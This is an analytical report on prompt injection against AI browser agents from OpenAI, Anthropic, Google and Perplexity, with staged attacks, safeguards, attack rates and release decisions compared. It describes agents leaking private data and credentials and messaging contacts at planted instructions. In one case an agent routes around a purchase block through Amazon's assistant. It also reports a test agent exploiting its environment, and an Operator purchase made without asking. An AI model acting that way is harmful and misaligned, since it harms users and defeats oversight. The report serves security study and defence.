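Atlas was the only browser on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete theft. In one version, a malicious page stole the content of another site's frame. In the other, a malicious frame stole from the page around it, as an advertisement might steal from an email inbox.

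The agents from the other three refused simple planted instructions, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner weren't trying to write sophisticated ones. A more determined attacker might have succeeded, so the refusals don't prove that these agents resisted attacks much better.

Atlas was more restrictive in some other ways. Its agent could not read several tabs at once, whereas Microsoft's Copilot in Edge freely read tabs from different sites. With agent mode off, Atlas did not read frames in the main tests, but it had sometimes read them in earlier tests, which suggests that this limit depended on the model's behaviour and not on software.

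In logged-out mode, the same theft would have given the attacker only what any visitor could see, because Atlas's agent had access to the user's personal version of a page only in logged-in mode.

The attack is also harder on real websites than on test pages. Many sites don't let other sites display them in a frame, and browsers often withhold the user's login from framed pages, so a malicious page will rarely be able to display someone's bank account. A malicious frame inside a page that shows private information is more worrying, because such a page may also carry advertisements from strangers.

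Roesner and Kohlbrenner found another risk that requires no planted instructions. Atlas and some other browsers mixed information from different sites in their chat history. If a user visited a fake bank website, the agent might later give the fake site's phone number as the real bank's.

OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full prompt injection attack, although the paper describes the theft on Atlas as a full proof of concept. The disagreement may be about the user's request. In the test behind the table's last column, the researchers asked agents to do what the page instructed, which few users would do. OpenAI could reasonably want to see Atlas fail after an ordinary request. That objection is about how easily an attacker can deceive the agent, and it doesn't affect how much the agent can read once deceived.

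Microsoft helped fund the research through gifts, and the researchers considered its Edge browser among the safer ones. But they also reported Edge's unusual access to tabs, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner published their test websites so that others could repeat the work.

The researchers warned users most strongly about Claude for Chrome, because it is a browser extension that can run its own code on any page. OpenAI now offers a Chrome extension too, but it came out after these tests, so they don't show whether it can do the same.

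### How often Atlas leaked data between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents leak data in this way. In each run, the user had the agent do a task on a page with private information, such as a bank, mailbox or pharmacy page, and then an ordinary task on a page containing planted instructions. Wang and colleagues counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact data the attacker wanted into the second page. They used invented data and mostly artificial websites.

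Atlas, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, or 66%. It did so in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where an attacker can write the whole page. On imitations of X, Discord, GitHub and Reddit, where an attacker would usually control only a post or comment, it leaked in 70 of 120 runs, or 58%.

The researchers wrote the text for these attacks by hand. They also tested adaptive attacks, in which another AI model rewrote the text based on how the agent had responded. The adaptive attacks raised the average leak rate on Reddit-style pages from 20% to 54% in tests of BrowserOS, an open-source browser, with GPT-5.4.

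Wang and colleagues had to operate Atlas by hand, so they did not run the adaptive attacks on it. A persistent attacker could therefore probably have exceeded 66% against that version.

Every run included an attack, and the agent had always just handled the private data the attacker wanted, so the 66% figure also doesn't measure how often Atlas leaks data in ordinary browsing sessions. When the researchers removed the planted text from the pages, they saw no leaks between separate pages.

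The figure is far above the 3.77% success rate that OpenAI reported two months later for hidden instructions against GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may well be safer, but the attacks and settings also differed. Either number may be a poor guide to how often prompt injection succeeds in general.

Wang and colleagues also built a defence for BrowserOS. The defence records which site each piece of data came from and asks the user before the agent writes that data on a different site. In their tests, it reduced leaks to zero and made tasks take about 2% to 6% longer.

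The result depends on users refusing the transfer when prompted. But unlike Operator's confirmations, the prompt doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, and most users can answer a question such as whether they want their bank details on Reddit.

### LayerX's puzzle

In June 2026, LayerX published a test of six AI browsers and extensions, including Atlas. The attacker controlled a web page whose puzzle persuaded the agent that it was in a game where normal rules didn't apply. For the attack to work, the user had to be signed in to GitHub and ask the agent to solve the puzzle. All six agents copied login credentials from a private GitHub page and gave them to the attacker. The credentials were harmless test data that LayerX had put there.

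LayerX does not say how many times it tried the attack, so six out of six means only that the attack worked at least once on each product. The Atlas result was already old when LayerX published it. LayerX had reported the flaw to OpenAI on 30 October 2025 and, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), said that OpenAI had fixed it.

LayerX also has a commercial interest in the subject. The day after Atlas launched, LayerX (2025) announced that its security product supported the browser. This is a reason to expect it to choose alarming examples, but not to assume the attack didn't work.

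### Zenity's newsletter

Zenity Labs presented its attacks on Atlas and other AI browsers in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference. SecurityWeek describes one in which the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment the attacker had written under the post led Atlas to a page with hidden instructions. The user was signed in to WhatsApp and Amazon in the same browser.

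In one demonstration, Atlas sent phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another, it put a tablet in the user's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address. *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Atlas refused to press the final purchase button, but then asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to complete the order, which Rufus did.

OpenAI's limit kept Atlas from pressing the button, but the attacker still got the tablet ordered because Amazon offered another way to buy that the limit didn't cover. OpenAI may face this problem more often as shops add their own assistants.

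Zenity reported the attacks to OpenAI in January 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* that OpenAI later strengthened Atlas and gave the same protections to the browser features in the ChatGPT app. Michael Bargury of Zenity said that Atlas had more safeguards and was less vulnerable than any other browser his company tested.

Zenity has a commercial interest too, and it announced $125 million in new funding the same week, according to CTech. But OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's report and says it strengthened its defences, so Zenity probably did not invent or greatly exaggerate the weakness.

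Others have exaggerated what the demonstration proves. The OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the WhatsApp messages as actual harm to users. An earlier entry in the same database, the OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025), more accurately classed an Atlas flaw from October 2025 as a hazard, because nobody had reported harm from it.

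OpenAI ended Atlas within days of Zenity's presentation. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers a flaw in a newer product, but none of the attacks described here targeted dots or Wallet.

### Which safeguards would have stopped the attacks

The table shows whether a confirmation or logged-out browsing could have prevented the main attacks. Operator had no logged-out mode, but its users could choose not to sign in.

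| Attack | Confirmation | Logged-out browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator leaks account details, February 2025 | Yes, but only before the data reached the attacker's page | Yes |
| Operator works in a fake browser, July 2025 | Unlikely, since the page looks genuine | No, because the user types the password during the attack |
| ChatGPT leaks data from a mailbox, 2025 | Yes, if the user recognises the data | No, because the user gave ChatGPT access to the mailbox |
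| Atlas carries data between a page and a frame, early 2026 | Yes, if it shows which data will go where | Yes, for data behind a login |
| Atlas leaks GitHub credentials, published June 2026 | Yes, before the agent reads the private page | Yes |
| Atlas messages WhatsApp contacts, August 2026 | Yes, before it sends the messages | Yes |
| Atlas orders a tablet, August 2026 | Yes, if it also covers requests to Amazon's assistant | Yes |

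Logged-out mode would have stopped most of these attacks, often with little inconvenience to the user. Signing up for a newsletter doesn't require access to WhatsApp or Amazon, and solving a puzzle doesn't require access to GitHub. Users who followed Stuckey's advice to stay logged out unless a task needed an account would have been safe from both Zenity's and LayerX's attacks.

But logged-out mode can't help someone who wants the agent to work through a mailbox, and who therefore depends more on confirmations.

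The attacks provide some evidence that confirmations help. Confirmations blocked most of Rehberger's attempts to change account settings, and in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, agents often stopped simple attacks by asking the user first. LayerX believes its attack would also have failed if the agent had asked the user before copying data from GitHub.

But frequent requests for approval make users less careful, according to earlier research that Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite, so OpenAI can't fix the gaps in the table just by having its agents ask before every step. It would do better to have software ask the user when private data is about to move to a different site, since that happened in most of the thefts and is rare in ordinary tasks.

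## Observation of real use: what an absence of reported harm shows

Staged attacks show that an agent can fail, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI is in a better position to find out because it runs the agents and can observe what they do for customers. It has given such observation as a reason for releasing new agents to a small group first.

### The argument for gradual release

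The argument has four premises:

1. OpenAI starts with few users and tight limits, so early failures do little harm.
2. It watches closely enough to notice most of the harm that occurs.
3. It finds little harm, or it finds problems and fixes them.
4. Harm will stay rare when OpenAI admits more users or loosens the limits.

If all four are true, OpenAI has a good reason to let its agents do more. But a first release with no reported harm proves little if OpenAI would have missed any harm, or if the less restricted version will work under different conditions.

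OpenAI itself made a large part of this argument when it launched Operator. Its outside testers came from twenty countries, but it advised them to avoid tasks that could do real harm. In some cases they attacked mock websites and emails. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings "may not fully capture the worst-case real-world risks". It therefore began with a limited group of users "to allow close monitoring of real-world usage", and planned to strengthen the safeguards before a broader release.

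OpenAI gave a similar reason for Wallet's small launch in November 2026, writing "We're starting with limited availability to ChatGPT Pro users, so we can learn". Chaya Nayak, who leads product for payments at OpenAI, said the goal was to work with merchants and card networks on a foundation "that's safe and easy to use", Constantin reports. Just before saying it wanted to learn, OpenAI discussed websites that block agents by accident and payment systems that fail to recognise agents' purchases as legitimate, so it may have wanted to learn mainly whether payments go through. But a shop can accept every payment from a dot even if some of the orders are wrong.

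### What OpenAI has published about real use

To check the argument, outsiders would need to know how many tasks the agents carried out, how many ended in a mistake, how often users declined to confirm an action, how many real attacks OpenAI's monitors blocked and how many purchases customers disputed. OpenAI does not appear to have published any of these figures for Operator, ChatGPT agent, Atlas or dots.

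OpenAI probably has many observations of real use. At Operator's launch, it planned to use automated and human review to look for abuse, and to track how well its safeguards worked. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it looks for potential attacks across its "global footprint" and can imitate real attackers' techniques in its own tests. It didn't say how many attacks it had seen or whether any had succeeded.

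OpenAI has a good reason to keep the details of a working attack private, since others could copy it. That reason hardly applies to aggregate figures, such as the share of purchases that users refused to approve.

OpenAI's published figures on real use mostly concern popularity and preferences. For example, OpenAI reported that more than 70% of Health users had chosen to skip certain permission requests, but it did not say whether anything had gone wrong for them.

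### Confirmed harm to users

The clearest public case of an OpenAI agent costing a user money occurred in February 2025, when Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, was testing Operator. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", gave it his address and let it use his logins for grocery delivery services. Operator bought a dozen eggs without asking him. The order, which involved the delivery service Instacart, came to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

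OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said in a statement that it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations", according to NZ Herald's reprint of the column. The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI knew of other cases. This would fit its own tests, in which Operator failed to ask for confirmation in 8% of the cases that called for it.

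Operator bought the item because it treated a request to find something as a request to buy it, not because anyone had attacked it. Takeover didn't stop the purchase either, presumably because Fowler's delivery account already had a card on file.

Fowler lost little from the unwanted egg purchase, and he could report it in his newspaper column, which most users don't have. The incident database relies on reports like his, so its single entry doesn't indicate how many other users had a similar experience. Fowler also reported that, in the same tests, Operator saved him from a misleading price offer by Comcast, an internet provider.

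OpenAI's staff openly acknowledged that Operator was unreliable, but a count of its failures was missing. Yash Kumar, who works on new products at OpenAI, told AARP during the preview that Operator could do many things but "also fails miserably at a lot of things".

There seems to be no confirmed public report of a similar loss from ChatGPT agent, Atlas or dots, although small losses rarely make the news. The demonstrated attacks on Atlas don't count as harm to users, because researchers staged them with their own accounts or invented data.

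An agent that OpenAI was testing carried out a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of OpenAI's consumer agents were involved. Scientific American reports that the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and that these models had found and exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's testing environment. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". The attack is weak evidence of how often a dot will mishandle someone's mailbox, because the models were working under different instructions and controls.

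OpenAI learned that its own agent was behind the attack only after investigating, even though the attack was serious and the victim was a technology company. A user whose agent leaks one email is much less likely to find out.

A second case is still unresolved. Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that Arizona has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over an "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI" agents. The investigation doesn't establish that this happened, or that one of OpenAI's consumer products was involved.

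### The rule of three

If OpenAI watched many sessions, each a single use of an agent, and saw no harm, agents could still cause harm too rarely for it to have appeared yet. A simple formula, the rule of three, gives an upper limit on how common that harm could be.

If each session independently has a probability *p* of harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if no harm is seen in *n* sessions, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing none would have been less than 5%.

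The same rule gives the 3% bound for OpenAI's test of dots, in which attackers failed in all 100 simulated mailboxes.

After a million sessions with no noticed harm, the bound would be three harms per million sessions. But this assumes that someone notices every harm. If people notice only a share *d* of harms, noticed harm occurs at the lower rate *p* × *d*, and the bound on all harm rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*nd*).

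Suppose that people notice 1% of harms. A million sessions with no noticed harm would be compatible with a rate of up to 3 harms per 10,000 sessions. At that rate, the million sessions would have included about 300 harms, of which people would have noticed three on average, with a 5% chance of noticing none. Over 100 million sessions, the same rate would result in about 30,000 harms.

The table shows how much the result depends on detection. All the inputs are illustrative because OpenAI has not published the number of sessions or the share of harms that anyone notices.

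| Share of harms noticed | Upper bound after 1,000,000 sessions with no noticed harm | Harms in 100 million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 per million | 300 |
| 50% | 6 per million | 600 |
| 10% | 30 per million | 3,000 |
| 1% | 300 per million | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 per million | 300,000 |

These are upper bounds, so the true number could be far lower, or even zero. If nobody has reported harm, the agent may have done none, or it may have done harm that nobody noticed.

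If OpenAI detects only 1% of harms, a million sessions with no reported harm provide only as much evidence as 10,000 sessions that it has checked thoroughly. OpenAI could therefore learn a lot from a modest audit, such as asking 10,000 randomly chosen customers whether a dot had bought the right item. If all of them answered and none reported a mistake, the rate of wrong purchases would probably be below 3 in 10,000. An audit of data theft would be harder, because users often can't tell whether their data has leaked.

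Operator's record includes one reported harm, the egg purchase. With one event instead of none, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7. Using the formula still requires the number of sessions, which only OpenAI knows.

### When a clean record doesn't carry over

The rule of three also assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones. With agents, there are several reasons to doubt this.

Most sessions may not test the agent's resistance to attack. Suppose that only 100 of the million sessions included a page with planted instructions. Even if OpenAI noticed every successful attack and saw none, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 3 in 100. If attackers later planted text that reached 100,000 sessions, up to 3,000 of those attacks could succeed. The other 999,900 harmless sessions are evidence about ordinary mistakes, but not about attacks.

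Attackers also have less reason to target a product with few users. Suppose that planting malicious instructions costs an attacker $1,000 in time and money, that 1% of the agents that read them obey, and that each success earns $50. If 1,000 agents read the instructions, the attacker earns $500, which is less than the attack cost. If 100,000 read them, the attacker earns $50,000. These invented figures show how attacks could be rare in a small release and common in a large one, even if the agent stays the same.

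More capable agents also attract attackers. OpenAI acknowledged that as its Atlas browser agent helps users do more, it becomes "a higher-value target of adversarial attacks". So expanding what an agent may do because no harm has been reported can itself bring attacks that were missing from the earlier record.

Attacks also don't occur independently. If a single planted comment fools many copies of the same agent, a year without attacks might be followed by thousands in one afternoon. An average over past sessions would not predict this.

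The limits in force during the first release also affect what OpenAI can learn from it. Suppose dots present 100,000 orders for approval and users reject 500 of them because the item or price is wrong. If users catch every wrong order, OpenAI will record no wrong purchases. But if OpenAI then lets dots buy without asking, about 500 wrong orders in every 100,000 will go through. To judge whether the pause for approval is still necessary, OpenAI needs to know how many orders users reject, and why.

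The first users may also differ from later ones. Dots' first personal customers had a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month, as Keverenge notes. People who pay that much may watch the agent more closely or connect more accounts to it. OpenAI hasn't published anything that shows which of these matters more, so it's hard to say whether there will be more or less harm on cheaper plans.

Finally, if an agent follows a planted instruction and OpenAI's monitors don't detect it, the record of the session may look like an ordinary task. Whenever OpenAI discovers a new kind of attack, it could search again through any old records it still has. It would then notice a larger share of harms, and an absence of reported harm would be better evidence that none occurred.

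### In defence of learning from use

Supporters of gradual release can reply that some harms are much easier to notice than others. A wrong purchase appears on a card statement, and the customer has a financial reason to complain. If half of all wrong purchases were reported, a million purchases with no reports would put the upper bound on wrong purchases at six per million. That would be good evidence that small purchases are safe under the limits that applied at the time.

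But reports of harm may not reach OpenAI. According to Newsroom America, Wallet's users deal directly with the businesses they buy from. Someone who receives the wrong kettle may send it back to the shop without telling OpenAI or the bank, and the shop will record an ordinary return. To find such cases, OpenAI would have to look beyond formal disputes.

Some customers may also stay silent because they approved the order, even if the agent misled them. Others may complain without result. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) makes this point about Google's payment record, which doesn't help when an agent buys something the user didn't approve. If customers learn that complaining doesn't get their money back, fewer will report mistakes, and the agent will appear to make fewer mistakes than it does.

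Another reply is that a small release limits the loss even if OpenAI misses some of the harm. If 10,000 people can each lose at most $100, the total loss can't exceed $1 million. This is a strong argument for starting small, but it weakens as OpenAI admits more users or raises the limits, so it can't justify the later expansion. It also doesn't cover leaked messages, because nobody can cap the harm they cause.

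Real use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss, which is the best argument for gradual release. OpenAI's 100 test tasks for Operator included a mistaken food order, but Fowler's request exposed a different failure. He asked for the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. A person might have wondered whether he wanted them bought, but Operator bought them without asking. In response, OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. Five months later, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in OpenAI's tests.

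That improvement may have had other causes, and the agent's overall rate of asking had barely changed. Still, this is how gradual release should work. A user encounters a problem, the loss is small, and the company corrects it before more people get the product. More testing before launch might not have found the problem, because OpenAI's testers would have had to think of wording that a customer used naturally.

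Real use is a good way to find failures that users can see. A lack of reported harm is much weaker evidence that hidden failures are rare, so OpenAI has to rely more on staged attacks to find them.

### Why OpenAI widened access to dots

Under the argument for gradual release, OpenAI would have opened dots to more people because the first users had come to little harm. In public, it mostly gave other reasons.

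Sam Altman told Ortiz that OpenAI started with Pro subscribers because dots need a lot of computing power and because it wanted to learn how people use them. For the first month, OpenAI didn't count dots' work towards subscribers' usage allowances, so people could try them on more tasks.

In December, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers at no extra cost and told Ortiz that greater efficiency had made this possible. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on dots, said that research had made the models more capable and more economical. As that progress continues, he said, "we're able to bring this to more people at different subscription points". Ortiz also reports that users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had waited longer because regulatory approvals took extra time.

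Altman's wish to learn is part of the case for gradual release, but OpenAI didn't say what it had learned by December. Ortiz describes the launch as generally well received, and was impressed by what a dot had noticed without being asked. Such reactions are evidence that dots are useful, but they don't rule out harm, because satisfied customers may not have noticed a theft and so couldn't report it.

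OpenAI presented the change as an efficiency gain, but it also widened permissions to include the use of saved logins. Even if nothing had gone wrong in the previous nine weeks, that record would not have covered saved logins. Dots had been able to pay through Wallet for less than three of those weeks.

OpenAI had given a similar reason in August, when it let the cloud browser work on signed-in websites. The company presented the change as a convenience that would let users "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working".

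OpenAI had published extensive safety tests of dots in September, and it may have reviewed real sessions before expanding access. But efficiency explains only why OpenAI could serve more people, and it isn't evidence that those people would be safe. OpenAI's public evidence on safety came from staged tests, not from the real use it had said it wanted to learn from.

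## Comparison: how Anthropic, Google and Perplexity staged the same permissions

Between July 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google (which makes Chrome and the Gemini models) and Perplexity (which runs an AI search engine) released agents that work in a browser where the user is already signed in. None of them had solved prompt injection either, so the differences in their pace give some idea of where OpenAI had a choice.

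### Anthropic: from 1,000 testers to every paid plan

In August 2025, Anthropic offered a Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, users could grant or revoke Claude's access to each website, and Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some categories of website, including financial services, adult and pirated content. Users could also try an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude asked for permission less often.

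Anthropic published attack success rates with the pilot. In 123 test cases run in autonomous mode, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one attack, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for a mailbox clean-up, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. The new safeguards stopped that attack.

Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic also considered it too high for a general release and wanted to get it "much closer to zero" first. It didn't say how close, but its condition was more specific than OpenAI's plan to expand Operator once OpenAI was confident in its safety.

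In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. It had tested the extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reported that, with improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks encountered by Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model, succeeded. The rate was 7.6% with the pilot's safeguards and 8.0% with none, so most of the improvement came from better safeguards around the model. Anthropic said these improvements had "informed our decision to expand", but that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

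The general release, on every paid plan, followed in August 2026, according to the reference list of *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on securing browser agents. By default, Claude no longer asks about every action. A classifier checks each action against the user's request, allows it if it seems safe and blocks it if it doesn't match the request. Users can switch this off and approve actions themselves. Anthropic took a year to reach a general release, but it removed many of the pauses for approval that had protected its first testers.

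Anthropic's announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, includes results from a harder test that used attacks supplied by professional testers. With the new safeguards, no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Against Claude Fable 5, 0.3% of attacks succeeded, all in low-severity scenarios.

Anthropic also ran the harder test on Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards it had in November 2025, and 16.7% of attacks succeeded. It had reported a 1.4% success rate for the same model when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. The two tests differ in several ways, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the 1.4% probably understated the risk those subscribers faced from skilled attackers. The 0% and 0.3% could turn out to be too low as well.

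The announcement doesn't mention the blocked categories, so it's unclear whether Claude still stays off bank websites.

### Google: a second model and a list of permitted sites

Google published the security design for its browser agent seven weeks before releasing the agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a main model that reads web pages and plans each step, and a second model, the "User Alignment Critic", that can veto the step. The critic receives only a short description of the proposed action, not the page itself, so text planted on the page can't reach it directly.

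In the kettle example, the critic should veto an attempt to open the user's mailbox, because that has nothing to do with buying a kettle. It might still approve adding the $95 model to the cart, because that fits the request unless the user gave a price limit and the description includes the price.

Google's design also limits which sites the agent may use for a task. Software keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A model that hasn't seen any web content decides which sites are relevant. If an attacker plants a hotel review that tells the agent to open the user's mailbox, the mailbox shouldn't be on either list. The limit helps less when the user asks the agent to deal with emails, because the mailbox then has to be on one of the lists.

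Google began with a simpler version that kept only the list of sites where the agent could act. This may explain why Gemini in Chrome could read a frame from another site, as University of Washington researchers found in early 2026.

Google released its auto browse agent on 28 January 2026 to US subscribers on its AI Pro and AI Ultra plans, as 9to5Google (2026) reported. According to Tabriz's *The new era of browsing*, the agent could from the start sign in to websites with passwords saved in Google's password manager if the user gave permission. The model doesn't see the passwords. OpenAI didn't give dots a similar permission until December 2026, about ten months after Google.

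Google was more restrictive about payments. According to its help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may hand the browser to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. The agent also aims to ask before starting a task, sending a message, changing data, submitting a form or opening a site with highly sensitive financial or health data. This list is close to Operator's original confirmation rule.

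Google warns on the help page that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission despite these pauses, and tells users "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task". Google also describes monitoring by the user as the most important protection.

In July 2026, Google connected Chrome to Gemini Spark, an assistant that works in the background. Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* says Spark can use saved passwords and the accounts the user is signed in to, but hands payments back to the user. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

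Auto browse spread slowly. By August, US subscribers could use it on Android phones, Sood (2026) reported in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*. In *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, Kanchwala says Google opened it to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in India in October. McNeal (2026) notes in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that Google added the cheaper AI Plus plan on 3 December, but only in the US and India, although it sells the plan in more than 160 countries and territories.

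Google measures how often attacks succeed against its agent. Parker writes that automated systems generate malicious websites to test the agent, and that engineers use the success rate to tell whether a change has weakened it. Google does not appear to have published the rate.

### Perplexity: free to everyone in twelve weeks

Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, on 9 July 2025. At first, only subscribers to its $200-a-month Max plan and some people on a waitlist could use it. Perplexity made it free for everyone on 2 October, by which time millions of people had joined the waitlist, according to PPC Land. Comet's agent can act in the user's signed-in accounts, including email and banking. The Decoder reports that Perplexity later described this as an "unexplored attack surface".

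Before the launch, Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses in Comet. In April 2025, Trail of Bits developed several attacks that stole a user's emails from Gmail. Its *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) explains that the user only had to ask Comet to summarise a page the attacker controlled. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the work helped Perplexity "identify and close these gaps before launch".

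Just over two weeks after the launch, researchers at Brave found that a similar attack still worked. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a test in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page with a malicious comment. Comet then read a one-time login code in the user's Gmail account and posted it publicly with the user's email address. An attacker could have used the code and address to take over the user's Perplexity account. Comet did this without further input from the user, so no confirmation prompt gave the user a chance to stop it.

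The repair took several attempts:

- On 25 July 2025, Brave reported the flaw.
- On 27 July, Perplexity introduced a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day.
- On 13 August, the flaw appeared to be fixed.
- On 20 August, Brave published its findings. It tested Comet again afterwards, found that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack and reported it a second time.

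Brave then found that Comet also followed instructions hidden in a screenshot. On 2 October, the day Comet became free to everyone, Brave told Perplexity that it would publish this second flaw, according to PPC Land. Brave was building its own browser agent, so it had a reason to publicise Comet's problems. But Perplexity acknowledged the first flaw within two days, which suggests that flaw was real.

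Perplexity also added safeguards. By December 2025, its Comet browser asked for approval before actions such as sending an email, changing a calendar or placing an order, according to Evoke Security (2025). Amazon has objected to Comet shopping on its site, and in November 2026 Perplexity faced a proposed class action over whether the setting for Comet's access to browsing history works, as Chen (2026) reports in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*.

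### The four companies side by side

In the table, "none known" means that the company does not appear to have published anything on the point.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First users | January 2025: US Pro subscribers (Operator) | August 2025: 1,000 Max subscribers | January 2026: US AI Pro and Ultra subscribers | July 2025: Max subscribers and some people on a waitlist |
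| General release | July 2025: Plus, Pro and Team (ChatGPT agent) | August 2026: every paid plan | Not yet; Google is adding plans and countries | October 2025: everyone, free |
| Default access to logins | Operator: none. Atlas: all open accounts, unless the user chose logged-out mode | Open accounts; permission for each site in the pilot | Open accounts; saved passwords with permission | Open accounts |
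| Purchases | Agent buys after approval; Wallet adds a security check | Pilot: Claude asked first. Later rule: none known | User completes the payment | Agent asks before ordering |
| Blocked categories | Many gambling, adult, drug and gun sites | Pilot: financial, adult and pirated content. Later rule: none known | None known; agent asks before opening banking and medical sites | None known |
| Published attack rate | 23% (January 2025); 0.21% (September 2026) | 11.2% (August 2025); 1.4% (November 2025); 0% to 0.3% (August 2026) | None known | None known for Comet |
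| Latest state, late 2026 | Dots on Plus can pay with some cards and use saved logins | Claude approves actions it considers safe, by default | AI Plus subscribers in the US and India have access | Comet is on computers and phones |

OpenAI was less cautious with signed-in browsers than Operator's small first release suggests. It gave all Plus, Pro and Business subscribers access to Atlas, its first agent for the user's own browser, on the first day. Two months earlier, Anthropic had given a similar permission to 1,000 people and published how often attacks succeeded. OpenAI could have done the same. It did offer a logged-out mode, which Anthropic's pilot is not known to have had.

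None of the four companies was the most cautious on every permission. Google let its agent use saved passwords early but left the final payment to the user. OpenAI instead let dots pay through Wallet nearly three weeks before they could use saved logins. Anthropic started with the smallest group of users, then made automatic approval the default for a much larger one.

### Why the attack rates can't be ranked

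The table doesn't show whether Claude was safer than OpenAI's agents in late 2025, or whether OpenAI caught up in 2026, because each company chose its own attacks and counted success differently. Of the attacks the model encountered in Anthropic's test, 1.4% succeeded. Another test might count a scenario as a failure if any of many attempts succeeds, which gives a much higher figure for the same agent.

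*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Perplexity and Purdue University, shows how much attack success rates depend on the test method. The researchers collected 32,187 pages with planted instructions that a browser agent in real use had read over about a year. They then tested seven AI models with planted instructions from this collection and an earlier one. The attacks succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks when the instructions were left unchanged, and in 30.66% to 95.41% when another model revised them after each failure, with up to 64 attempts per task.

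| Model | Unchanged attack | Revised attacks | Revised attacks that had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |

Ranked by the unchanged attacks, GPT-5.5 looks safer than Sonnet 5. Ranked by the revised attacks, it looks much less safe.

Sonnet 5 is also one of the models for which Anthropic reported a rate of 0%. The two results are consistent because Chen and colleagues tested the model without Anthropic's product safeguards, gave the attacker many tries and counted attacks even if they only altered the agent's answer. Their last column covers attacks that had to change something outside the answer, which is closer to what most users would consider serious harm.

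The collection also shows that strangers do plant instructions for agents to find, on thousands of pages. OpenAI's publications leave open whether this happens. But Chen and colleagues started mainly from pages that a detector had already flagged, so the collection doesn't show how often an agent meets an attack in ordinary browsing. It also doesn't include an attack success rate for Comet.

### Competition or safety evidence

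If safety evidence determined the timing, each company would set a condition, publish results that met it and then admit more users. Anthropic came closest to this. It said the attack rate had to fall, reported lower rates at each later stage and wrote in August 2026 that its defences "give us the confidence" to release the extension generally. But it never said what rate would be low enough, so it could have set the standard after seeing the results.

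If competition determined the timing, companies would expand soon after their rivals did, whatever their tests showed. Perplexity fits this explanation better. It made Comet free less than two months after Brave had disclosed a serious flaw in it, and called it "the most sought-after AI product of the year". In November 2025, Perplexity brought Comet to Android, which Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025) presented as a challenge to Google. A Perplexity spokesperson said that many phone makers and wireless providers had asked to include Comet.

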